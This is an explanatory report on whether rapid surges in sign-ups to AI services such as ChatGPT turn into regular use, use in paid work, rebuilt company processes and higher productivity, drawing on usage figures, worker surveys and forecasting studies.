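# Whether surges in AI sign-ups lead to deep economic integration

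## The question and the steps from sign-up to output

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. ChatGPT, which brought it to the general public, came out in November 2022. By September 2026 its maker, the American company OpenAI, had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). But American workers used generative AI in only 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to a survey estimate in *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

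The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The first counts people worldwide who used an OpenAI product at least once in a week, for any purpose. The second is a share of hours among employed adults aged 18 to 64 in one country, and it includes AI from any company. Someone who only asks ChatGPT one question on a Sunday evening is counted in the first number but doesn't add to the second.

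A sign-up surge is a rapid rise, over days or months, in the number of people who open an account with an AI service or first try one. The standard example is ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within about two months of its launch, faster than almost any other product in history, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) noted in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Such surges matter to forecasters who work with sudden-impact scenarios, in which AI's effect on the economy or society jumps within months or a few years. A common objection to these scenarios is that new technologies take a long time to spread. A record surge of users would weaken this objection and support the scenarios if it showed that AI can enter the economy abruptly. But if most of the new users ask an occasional question and otherwise work as before, the scenarios must rest on other evidence.

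Analysts have offered both readings. Epoch AI treats the 100 million users as a clear case of fast adoption, though it distinguishes the number of users from how much each person uses AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took an earlier version of the contrast as a sign that adoption happens at human speed. At the time, some 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

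### Five steps

Narayanan divides the life of a technology into stages and matches each to a kind of evidence. Benchmarks (standard tests) suit new methods, and uplift studies, which measure how much a tool improves people's work, suit products. Surveys suit early adoption, and economic indicators suit the late stage, when organisations, laws and habits adapt. Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. He observes that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The path from early adoption to the late stage is long, so it helps to divide it into five steps.

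1. Sign-up. A person opens an account or tries a service for the first time. Success is a new user, and a single visit is enough.
2. Regular use. The person comes back. Success is someone who is still an active user months after the first visit. An active user is anyone who used the service at least once in a stated period: a day, a week or a month.
3. Use in paid work. A worker brings AI into tasks for an employer or a client. Success is a noticeable share of working hours.
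4. Rebuilt company processes. A firm changes its procedures, roles or products so that they depend on AI. Success is a changed way of working that outlasts the trial project.
5. Higher output. Success is a rise in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, first in the firm's own accounts and eventually in national statistics.

At the second step, the number of users depends a good deal on whether they are counted by day, week or month. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% of Americans used ChatGPT in a given week around the spring of 2025, and that 7.4% used it on a given day. Comparing one company's monthly users with another's weekly users therefore means little.

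Not everyone takes the steps in order. A bank can build a language model into its fraud checks through a direct connection between computers and reach the fourth step without any employee opening an account. A translator who works alone has no company process to rebuild, so she may go from the third step to the fifth within a week.

### An office of 100 people

In an invented office of 100 people that processes invoices for other companies, 80 people have an account with an AI service and 40 use AI in any given week, but no procedure has changed. A clerk types the details of each invoice into a database, a supervisor approves it and a third person pays it, just as they did five years ago. Adoption in this office is 80% if measured by accounts, 40% if measured by weekly use, and zero if measured by changes to its written procedures.

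Economists call the share of people or firms that use a technology the extensive margin, and how much those users use it the intensive margin. Suppose that 40 of an office's 100 workers use AI in a given week, for three hours each, and that everyone works 40 hours. The office then works 4,000 hours, 120 of them with AI. Its hours assisted, the share of all work hours in which workers report using generative AI, is 3%. This is the product of the two margins, 40% of workers times 7.5% of each user's hours. A change in either margin alone can raise hours assisted. It would reach 4.5% if 20 more people used AI for three hours each, or if the original 40 went from three hours to four and a half.

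The 6.3% estimate is based on workers' own reports of their AI use. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, ask people on how many days of the previous week they used generative AI for their job. Respondents then pick a band for the time they spent on it on those days, from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours. The bands give a lower and an upper bound, and the economists publish the midpoint. A clerk who used AI on all five days for between 15 minutes and an hour a day would have a lower bound of 1.25 hours, an upper bound of five hours and a midpoint of just over three. Non-users count as zero. The method is rough, but forecasters have adopted the measure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put it to 339 experts, whose median forecast was that AI would assist in 18% of US work hours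 by 2030.

A simpler split in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), by the same three economists, gives a first impression of both margins. In late 2024, 27% of American workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, 10% on every workday and 17% on only some days.

The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, measures time saved, which is the extra hours that workers say they would have needed without generative AI, as a share of all work hours. If each user's three assisted hours in the office would otherwise have been four, each user saves an hour and the office saves 40, or 1% of its 4,000 hours. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises if the clerks use the saved hours to process more invoices or go home early. If they instead wait for a supervisor whose own pace has not changed, the office pays for the same 4,000 hours and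 gets the same number of invoices.

This office has shallow use, meaning occasional or single-task use that leaves the surrounding work process unchanged. A clerk asks a chatbot to polish an email to a supplier, but the office still processes the invoice as it did before. Deep integration is use in which a firm has rebuilt its processes, roles or products so that they depend on AI. In a rebuilt office, software might read each invoice, match it to an order and pay the routine ones, while the clerks handle only the exceptions and the supervisor checks samples. One rough test is to switch the AI off for a day. The 40 people in the first office would work a little more slowly, while invoices would pile up in the rebuilt one. A good deal of use falls between these two because it is heavy but personal, as when a clerk consults a chatbot all day inside an unchanged procedure, so hours assisted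 can climb without any firm reaching the fourth step.

Economists also use the word "shallow" in a related sense. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call American adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but fewer than half of workers use it in most of them. In a column of the same title, republished by Equitable Growth (2026), they report that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations but exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks. These figures measure how many people in the same line of work use AI. They are compatible with shallow use in the office's sense but do not establish it, since a survey of individuals reveals little about whether their employer has redesigned anything.

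Some of the 40 weekly users may also be using AI through personal accounts or without their employer's approval. This unsanctioned use does not appear in the office's software bills, and a researcher who asks managers can get a different figure from one who asks staff.

### What AI can do and what people use it for

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people use them for. There would be one if the clerks' AI service could already read, match and pay invoices, but they used it for emails. OpenAI has promoted the term in more than one sense. Its economic blueprint for the European Union (OpenAI, 2026) applies it to the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) instead compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture. A firm could use everything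 a model offers and gain nothing, which would close the gap in the first sense but leave it wide in the second. The first sense is easier to work with because researchers can observe use long before anyone knows its value.

OpenAI's explanation for the gap resembles the five steps. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* distinguishes access to AI from "agency", the ability and incentive to use it for something that matters. In the invented office, eighty people have access. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, points to shallow use by most people and companies, and to firms' light integration of AI tools into their workflows (Fortune, 2026).

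Measuring the gap is harder. *How countries can end the capability overhang*, written by George Osborne for OpenAI, says that the typical power user relies on about seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the typical user. That ratio compares two groups of users but doesn't show how close either comes to using everything the systems can do. OpenAI measures this use by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while it works through a problem, so the ratio reflects how much reasoning the model does more than the value of the result. OpenAI also sells the products it recommends using more deeply.

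### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, raises productivity across an economy for many years, whereas an ordinary innovation improves one product or trade. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), gives three characteristics of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further innovations around it, and its core keeps improving. AI appears to them to have all three. Adoption is high and growing, companies are developing coding assistants, search tools and chips to go with the models, and the models themselves are improving rapidly. But they also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore a claim about its eventual reach, not about how soon it will get there.

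The timing depends partly on complementary investment, which is the spending on data, training, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it raises productivity. In the invented office, somebody would have to clean up the supplier records, connect the AI to the payment system and decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. If this work takes 400 of the 4,000 weekly hours for half a year, the office processes about a tenth fewer invoices with the same paid hours. Its measured productivity falls, even though the staff are building a useful new process. Once that process runs well, productivity rises above its old level. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for this pattern, in which measured productivity stalls or falls while firms make complementary investments, then rises. Flat productivity figures are therefore hard to interpret, because they fit the early part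 of a J-curve and a technology that does very little equally well.

### A jump in capability and a jump in economic effect

If a developer released a model tonight that could do all of an office's invoice work, AI capability would jump, but there would be no economic effect until the office connected the model, tested it and changed who approves what. Output could also jump even if the models had barely improved, if thousands of offices had spent years preparing and then switched over in the same quarter.

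Tom Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish capabilities takeoff speed from impact takeoff speed. The first is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and surpasses human level, and the second is how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same period. Davidson's full report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Both points depend on what AI could automate, so AI can reach the second while firms automate far less than the technology allows.

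Any forecast of AI's economic effects therefore combines a forecast of what the systems will be able to do with a forecast of how they will spread, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. To separate the two, they gave economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that described capabilities but not adoption. A capability counted only if an AI system could match humans on cost and reliability. The researchers also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay actual use.

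The answers, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, show that the same person can expect substantial AI progress but only a small rise in economic growth. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4% on average. In the moderate one, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced human five days. Yet their median forecast for annual growth in US output was 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projection. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, one of the reasons they gave was that productivity gains from electricity, cars and personal computers came decades after those technologies spread.

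Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Counts of accounts and assisted hours bear on the disagreement about economic effects, because forecasters can learn from them how quickly people and firms take up existing models. These counts don't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

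## From sign-ups to regular use

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not OpenAI, estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported their note for the news agency Reuters. The analysts relied on Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. They estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, according to the American think tank ITIF, and 100 million monthly users in January. On an average day in January it had about 13 million unique visitors, more than twice as many as in December.

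The New York Times published a much lower figure at about the same time. Two people who knew the numbers told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut and received roughly five million visits a day. Willison (2023) quoted the passage in a blog post, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, and judged it much more reliable than the UBS figure, which relied on Similarweb's estimates of traffic from data that some browser extensions collect.

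Different definitions may account for part of the gap. Similarweb counts people who reach the website, and ITIF noted that ChatGPT's servers often overloaded, so some of those visitors may have left without an answer. But visits should outnumber visitors, because one person can make several visits in a day. The newspaper's five million visits are fewer than half of Similarweb's 13 million visitors. At least one set of numbers was probably far off, and people who had seen OpenAI's records were in a better position to know. The surge was fast on either count. At 15 million new users a month, ChatGPT would have reached 100 million in about seven months. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch and Instagram took two and a half years, according to data in Hu's article.

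The ratio of daily to monthly users gives a first idea of how often people came back. It is 13% in the UBS figures, so the average January user visited on about four of the month's 31 days. In the newspaper's figures it is at most 17%, and lower if some people visited more than once a day. The two sources give roughly similar estimates of how often people used ChatGPT, although their estimates of how many people used it differ.

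An average of four days is compatible with very different habits. All 100 million people could have used ChatGPT on four days each, or 10 million could have used it every day while the other 90 million used it about once. The average also understates how often new users came back, since someone who started on January 25 had only a week to return. And it doesn't show whether people kept using ChatGPT in February.

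### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT's initial pace of growth did not last. Pastis (2023) reported in *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says* that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell for the first time in June 2023, by 9.7% on Similarweb's estimate. Unique visitors fell by 5.7%. The article linked the fall to young people having less homework in the summer.

OpenAI usually publishes weekly users, a stricter count than the monthly one UBS used. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, as Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Much of that growth came in 2025, when weekly users rose from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million in August, or roughly 50 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025).

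Growth then slowed for most of a year. OpenAI had wanted to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but in February 2026 it announced 900 million. By July 31 it was reporting more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later the total was 1.2 billion, a gain of 200 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In early December OpenAI still put the total at over 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI chose when to release these round numbers, so the pauses and leaps may partly reflect its timing.

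The surge of early 2023 accounts for little of the present total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if all 100 million people in the UBS estimate had become weekly users and stayed, they would make up only 8% of that total, while the rest joined over more than three years.

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are counted weekly, so the gap between the two is larger than these figures suggest. A fairer comparison comes from a late 2025 poll of American registered voters by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research, which found that about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini.

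A company can also raise its user count by putting AI inside a product that people already use. Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Epoch AI thinks this probably explains the assistant's reported 1 billion monthly users. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of them meant to use it and how many opened it once by accident. In Epoch AI's poll, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but this is weak evidence about the worldwide total because WhatsApp is most popular outside the United States. Google's search engine, which now has an AI mode, raises the same difficulty. Bundled AI requires little or no sign-up, and its number of users mostly reflects how popular the surrounding product already was.

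### The PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* is the best-known comparison with older technologies. By late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The economists found that it had spread faster overall than both the PC and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. It had also spread faster than the PC at work, but by a smaller margin.

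A free chatbot can gain users faster than the PC did for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness. Someone had to build and buy a machine for each new PC user. ChatGPT runs in data centres, and people use it on phones and laptops they already own, so a new user can start within minutes. Households and companies had already spent decades buying the computers and internet equipment it relies on. News of ChatGPT also spread quickly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of its early success to posts that went viral on Twitter and Reddit.

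The low cost also makes each new user weaker evidence of lasting interest. A family that bought a PC in the 1980s had spent a lot of money and presumably meant to use it, while someone who tried ChatGPT in January 2023 paid nothing and could stop using it the same day.

The result also depends on the start date. For the PC, it could be 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, or 1981, when the IBM PC did. The later date makes PC adoption look four years faster. For generative AI, it could be November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, or 2020, when developers could first use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Epoch AI responds that starting from GPT-3 would add only about two years to the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users. It sees no good reason to start before about 2020, because earlier language models were much worse and less useful.

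Epoch AI fitted a trend to the spread of older household technologies and extended it to 2022. On that trend, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and about 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT had 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years and 30% about six months later. Even if the count starts two and a half years earlier, with GPT-3, ChatGPT took about half as long as the trend predicts. The trend is rough, since it covers households rather than individuals and leaves out every technology that never reached 70% of households. But the resulting errors would have to be very large to reverse the finding that ChatGPT spread faster than the trend.

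The claim about work is less secure. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and concluded that work adoption had been "as fast as" the PC's. The published version puts the share at 27% and calls adoption "faster". If four percentage points can change the conclusion, a different starting date could too. The paper's rule of starting from the first mass-market product is reasonable, and it treats GPT-3 much like the hobbyist kits that came before the Apple II. Still, the safe conclusion is that generative AI entered American workplaces about as fast as the PC or somewhat faster, while it entered people's lives in general much faster than either the PC or the internet.

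Even for two free websites, a comparison of growth rates depends on the starting dates used. AFP says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* counts from launch day and gets eight and a half. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, which would explain most of the difference. ChatGPT was faster by either count, and its figure is for weekly users, while Facebook's is for monthly users.

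### Threads

Other free apps are a closer match for ChatGPT than the PC is, and at least one gained its first users much faster. Threads, a social network that Meta launched on July 5, 2023 to compete with Twitter, reached 100 million sign-ups in five days, according to EMARKETER's *Threads’ user engagement decline could spell trouble for advertising potential*. Instagram users could join with their existing accounts, often in one or two taps.

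Most people who signed up for Threads soon stopped using it. A week after the launch, the number of daily users had fallen by 20% and the time people spent in the app by half, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that EMARKETER cites. Similarweb's figures for Android phones show a steeper fall, from 49 million daily users on July 7 to 23.6 million on July 14 (Fortune, 2023). By the end of the month, Threads had fewer than 8 million daily users, 82% below its peak of 44 million, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%* (Morris, 2023).

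Meta's executives had answered the first reports calmly. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that every new product has an initial peak and trough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed that tens of millions of people were coming back daily. According to Sensor Tower's numbers, that was no longer true two weeks later. But later growth supported Mosseri's view. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2023 that Threads had just under 100 million monthly users, and Mosseri announced more than 400 million in August 2025.

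Projecting from the first five days of Threads would have greatly overestimated its use by August 2023, while projecting from the first month would have missed its later growth. The ratio of daily users was no better as a guide. At its peak, Threads had about 44 daily users for every 100 sign-ups, compared with 13 for every 100 monthly users of ChatGPT in January 2023. Yet Threads lost most of its daily users within the next four weeks, while ChatGPT lost about 6% of its visitors in its first month of decline. Finding out whether a surge will last requires tracking the same people for months.

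### Whether people used ChatGPT more after signing up

People who stayed with ChatGPT probably came to use it more, since the number of daily users grew at least as fast as the total. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, ChatGPT had about 160 million daily users in March 2025 and about 500 million users in all a month later. If only 13% of monthly users had come on an average day, as in January 2023, ChatGPT would have needed about 1.2 billion monthly users that spring. It almost certainly had fewer, so the average user was probably coming back more often. The numbers for the two years come from different sources, so the size of the change is uncertain.

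Better evidence comes from following cohorts, groups of people who signed up at about the same time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's records up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the service. The researchers used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts, without reading the messages themselves. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, cohorts became more active over time because the models improved and people discovered new uses for them.

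OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they had at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the beginning of May 2026 and followed them until the end of May. Only accounts opened in about the first six weeks of that period could have reached the six-month mark.

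The 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people quit. Suppose 100 people start by sending two messages a day each, and 40 of them quit. If the other 60 increase to three messages a day, each remaining user sends 50% more, but the group's total falls from 200 messages a day to 180. OpenAI excludes anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, and these are the clearest cases of sign-ups that didn't lead to regular use. Its note on method leaves unclear whether people who quit later are counted as sending zero messages.

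The doubling of tasks is even weaker evidence. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so the count cannot fall, even for someone who opens ChatGPT less often each month. A user who asked for a recipe in October, a cover letter in January and nothing since would have doubled their range of tasks.

Measurements from outside the company mostly show slower change. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, only about 6% more than in March. But Gemini users' daily time rose from about 5 minutes to 11 over the same months. Traffic to ChatGPT's website was flat from September, though Similarweb's figures miss people who had moved to the app. Among American registered voters, the share who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November.

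Surveys that go further back have conflicting results. The Pew Research Center found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with AI. A Gallup poll found that the share who used it at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. Epoch AI compared the two and was surprised by Pew's result, but did not resolve the conflict.

The amount of text that the models process has grown much more than the time people spend using them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that token volume across the company's systems had risen 50-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had only about tripled, so Epoch AI calculates that volume per user may have grown up to 20-fold. But the total could include text from other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, and longer answers raise it even if people ask no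 more questions.

Few people used the strongest models, the reasoning models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. These had been available since late 2024, but before August 2025 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan cited these figures, which came from Altman, in a conversation that O'Reilly published, and took them as a sign that habits and skills change more slowly than the technology. That is plausible, but access was also limited. Epoch AI points out that free accounts either lacked the best models or could use them only a limited number of times. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could switch to longer reasoning automatically, so users no longer had to know which model to pick. The earlier percentages therefore describe an older version of the product. In December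 2025, though, Epoch AI still found that only a small fraction of users regularly used the reasoning functions.

Payment is another indication of how much people value a service. The paying share of ChatGPT's users fell between early 2024 and the spring of 2025, because free users arrived faster than subscribers, but it has since doubled.

| Date | Users | Paying users | Paying share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
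| January 2024 | 110 million | 6 million | 5.5% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | 350 million | 16 million | 4.6% | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4.0% | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 50 million | about 6% | DoNews |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | over 100 million | about 8% | DoNews |

The February figure covers individual subscribers only, and OpenAI reported another 9 million paying business users at the time. Part of the rise may come from ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan, which would make a subscription a weaker sign of heavy use than it was in 2024. Even so, 100 million paying users is about the size of the entire user base in the UBS estimate.

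Reddit posts suggest that users are growing more familiar with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues studied 137,154 posts from the first three years of the site's main ChatGPT forum. Among posts that asked for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it did not work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Posts about advanced use, such as organising or searching old chats, also became more common. People who write on Reddit are younger and more often male than the public, and they post about what seems worth mentioning, so a topic can fade because it has become routine. The researchers interpret the decline in posts about programming this way, although some of those discussions may have moved to specialist forums.

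Regular users do not always become more skilled or ambitious. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares people who used a chatbot on many days with people who used it on few. On Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the more frequent users held more conversations a day, sent more messages per conversation and wrote more complex messages. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot, the only clear jump was between people who came on a single day and people who came back. Because these comparisons are between different people, frequent Copilot users may have been more demanding from their first day rather than become so through practice.

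### What people use it for

People most often use AI to look something up. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for information, 32% for writing, 30% for advice and 18% for technical tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ChatGPT records, where practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Of all messages, 49% asked for information or advice, 40% gave ChatGPT a task such as drafting a text or writing code, and the remaining 11% were mainly personal reflection and play.

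The share of messages on consumer accounts that concerned work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, as Gizmodo reported from the same study. Work messages still more than tripled, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, but other messages grew about eightfold.

Together with the shares, these growth rates imply that the total number of messages grew nearly sixfold in the year to June 2025. If the number of weekly users roughly tripled, as Epoch AI estimates it did in the year to November 2025, the average user sent about twice as many messages as before, but only about a tenth more messages about work. On this rough calculation, use deepened, but almost entirely outside work.

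The arrival of new users with different interests explains only a little of the shift toward non-work use. Chatterji and colleagues found that later cohorts sent only a slightly larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones, and that most messages in every cohort were unrelated to work. So early adopters had also increasingly used ChatGPT for private purposes.

David Deming, who worked on both this study and the surveys of American workers, called the findings "more wholesome and practical than I expected" in a Harvard (2025) article. He also thought they would disappoint people who predict huge productivity gains. His co-authors at OpenAI put more weight on better decisions, at work and at home, including some benefits that GDP does not capture. The two views are compatible, because a person can benefit from good advice about a rash or a rental contract without producing more for an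 employer.

The work share continued to fall after the study ended. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline from July 2024 to December 2025 in a sample of 100,000 conversations, and OpenAI reported that the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter of 2026 was in line with past trends. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) takes a global work share of 37.3% from OpenAI's data, which is higher than this trend suggests but might be an average over a longer period.

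Samples from outside OpenAI vary even more. In the same Australian paper, work accounts for 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat. In the Indian sample of *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, work accounts for 18.5%. The Indian users were younger and included many students, whose coursework the researchers counted separately. A worldwide percentage therefore averages over large differences between groups of users, and it can change when the mix of users or countries changes.

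People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something when they use it for work as when they use it privately, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A request to rewrite a report comes closer to replacing labour than a question about a holiday does, so work messages may matter more to the economy than their share of messages suggests.

OpenAI's figures on the work share all leave out a large part of work use, because they cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and Codex, the firm's tool for programmers, and warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The omission matters more as employers buy company accounts. A programmer who moves from a personal ChatGPT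 account to Codex lowers the work share in these records, even if she now uses AI for most of the day.

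## From regular use to hours of work

Surveys of workers can count the use that OpenAI's consumer records miss, because respondents can report using AI from any company and on any account. The Real-Time Population Survey is the most detailed one in the United States and the source of the 6.3% estimate of hours assisted. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard added questions about generative AI to it in August 2024 and have repeated them every quarter since.

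### How the survey works

About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer each round online, for less than three dollars each, according to the economists' working paper for Equitable Growth. They belong to a panel of about 15 million people run by Qualtrics, a commercial survey company. Because the panel is not a random sample of Americans, the economists invite people in proportions that match the population and weight the answers to agree with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment.

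People who join online panels may still be keener on technology than the general population. To check this, the economists compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and an early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the share at 29% later that year. The economists have since raised their figure to 32%, so the two results are further apart than they first appeared, although ChatGPT was also gaining users between the surveys.

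They raised it because the questions had been in a flawed order. Until August 2025, respondents were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who answered no skipped the rest. Some people may have guessed that a "no" would shorten the survey. In a randomised test, 79.6% of those given the old order said they had heard of it, compared with 88.4% of those first asked whether they used it. The economists then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised reported use by five to six percentage points, according to the online appendix of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The correction did not account for how intensively people used AI.

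Between 1% and 7% of all work hours were assisted by AI in late 2024. The range around the published midpoint is wide because of the bands for hours assisted, described earlier.

People who used generative AI at work in the past week also report the time it saved them in bands. They see the number of hours they reported working and choose how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, from less than one hour to more than four. The top band therefore includes both someone who saves five hours and someone who saves 15.

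### Late 2024 to mid-2026

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI at all for their job rose in every quarter after late 2024. Time saved rose in most quarters.

| Quarter | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 1.41% |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 1.62% |
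| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.81% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 2.17% |

The share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 26.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to the FRED Blog, and reached 15.1% in computer and mathematical occupations in Bick and colleagues' series.

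The blog post gives 1.6% as the starting value for time saved, but that is the value for the first quarter of 2025. Bick and colleagues' series begins a quarter earlier, at 1.41%. The post does not date its 4.1% figure for hours assisted. That figure is probably from the last quarter of 2024, because the series starts then in ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey*, a catalogue of the data, and 4% is the midpoint of the 1% and 7% bounds for late 2024.

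### From users to hours saved

The time that AI saves across the economy depends on how many workers use it, how much of their work they use it for, and how much each assisted hour saves. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, lists much the same three factors for judging whether AI is raising productivity. As an equation:

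S = u × d × r

S is the share of all work hours saved, u is the share of workers who use AI in a given week, d is the share of those users' hours in which AI assists them, and r is the number of hours saved per assisted hour. In the second quarter of 2026, u was 0.392 and S was 2.17%. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, so d was 0.161 (6.3% divided by 39.2%) and r was 0.344 (2.17% divided by 6.3%).

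0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 = 0.0217

For a user with a 40-hour week, this means working with AI for 6.4 hours and saving 2.2 hours. Work that takes an hour with AI would otherwise have taken about an hour and 20 minutes, so AI cuts the time by about a quarter.

The equation cannot be used to check what workers report, because d and r are calculated by dividing one survey result by another, so the product has to match the survey. It also assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks, since u counts people while the other quantities count hours. In late 2024, AI users worked about 5% longer than comparable non-users. If that still holds, d is closer to 15.6% than to 16.1%, a small difference.

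The midpoints matter much more for r. In late 2024, AI saved 1.41% of work hours and assisted between 1% and 7% of them, so an assisted hour could have saved anything from 12 minutes to well over an hour. The 2.2 hours per user depend only on time saved and the number of users, so any error in hours assisted cancels out.

The value of r also varies among workers. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) compares occupations in late 2024. Time saved was only 1.7 percentage points higher in occupations where hours assisted were 10 points higher, about half of what an r of 0.34 would predict. Heavy users may turn to AI for tasks where it helps less, or the top band may not capture all of their savings. Either way, doubling the hours assisted would not necessarily double the reported savings.

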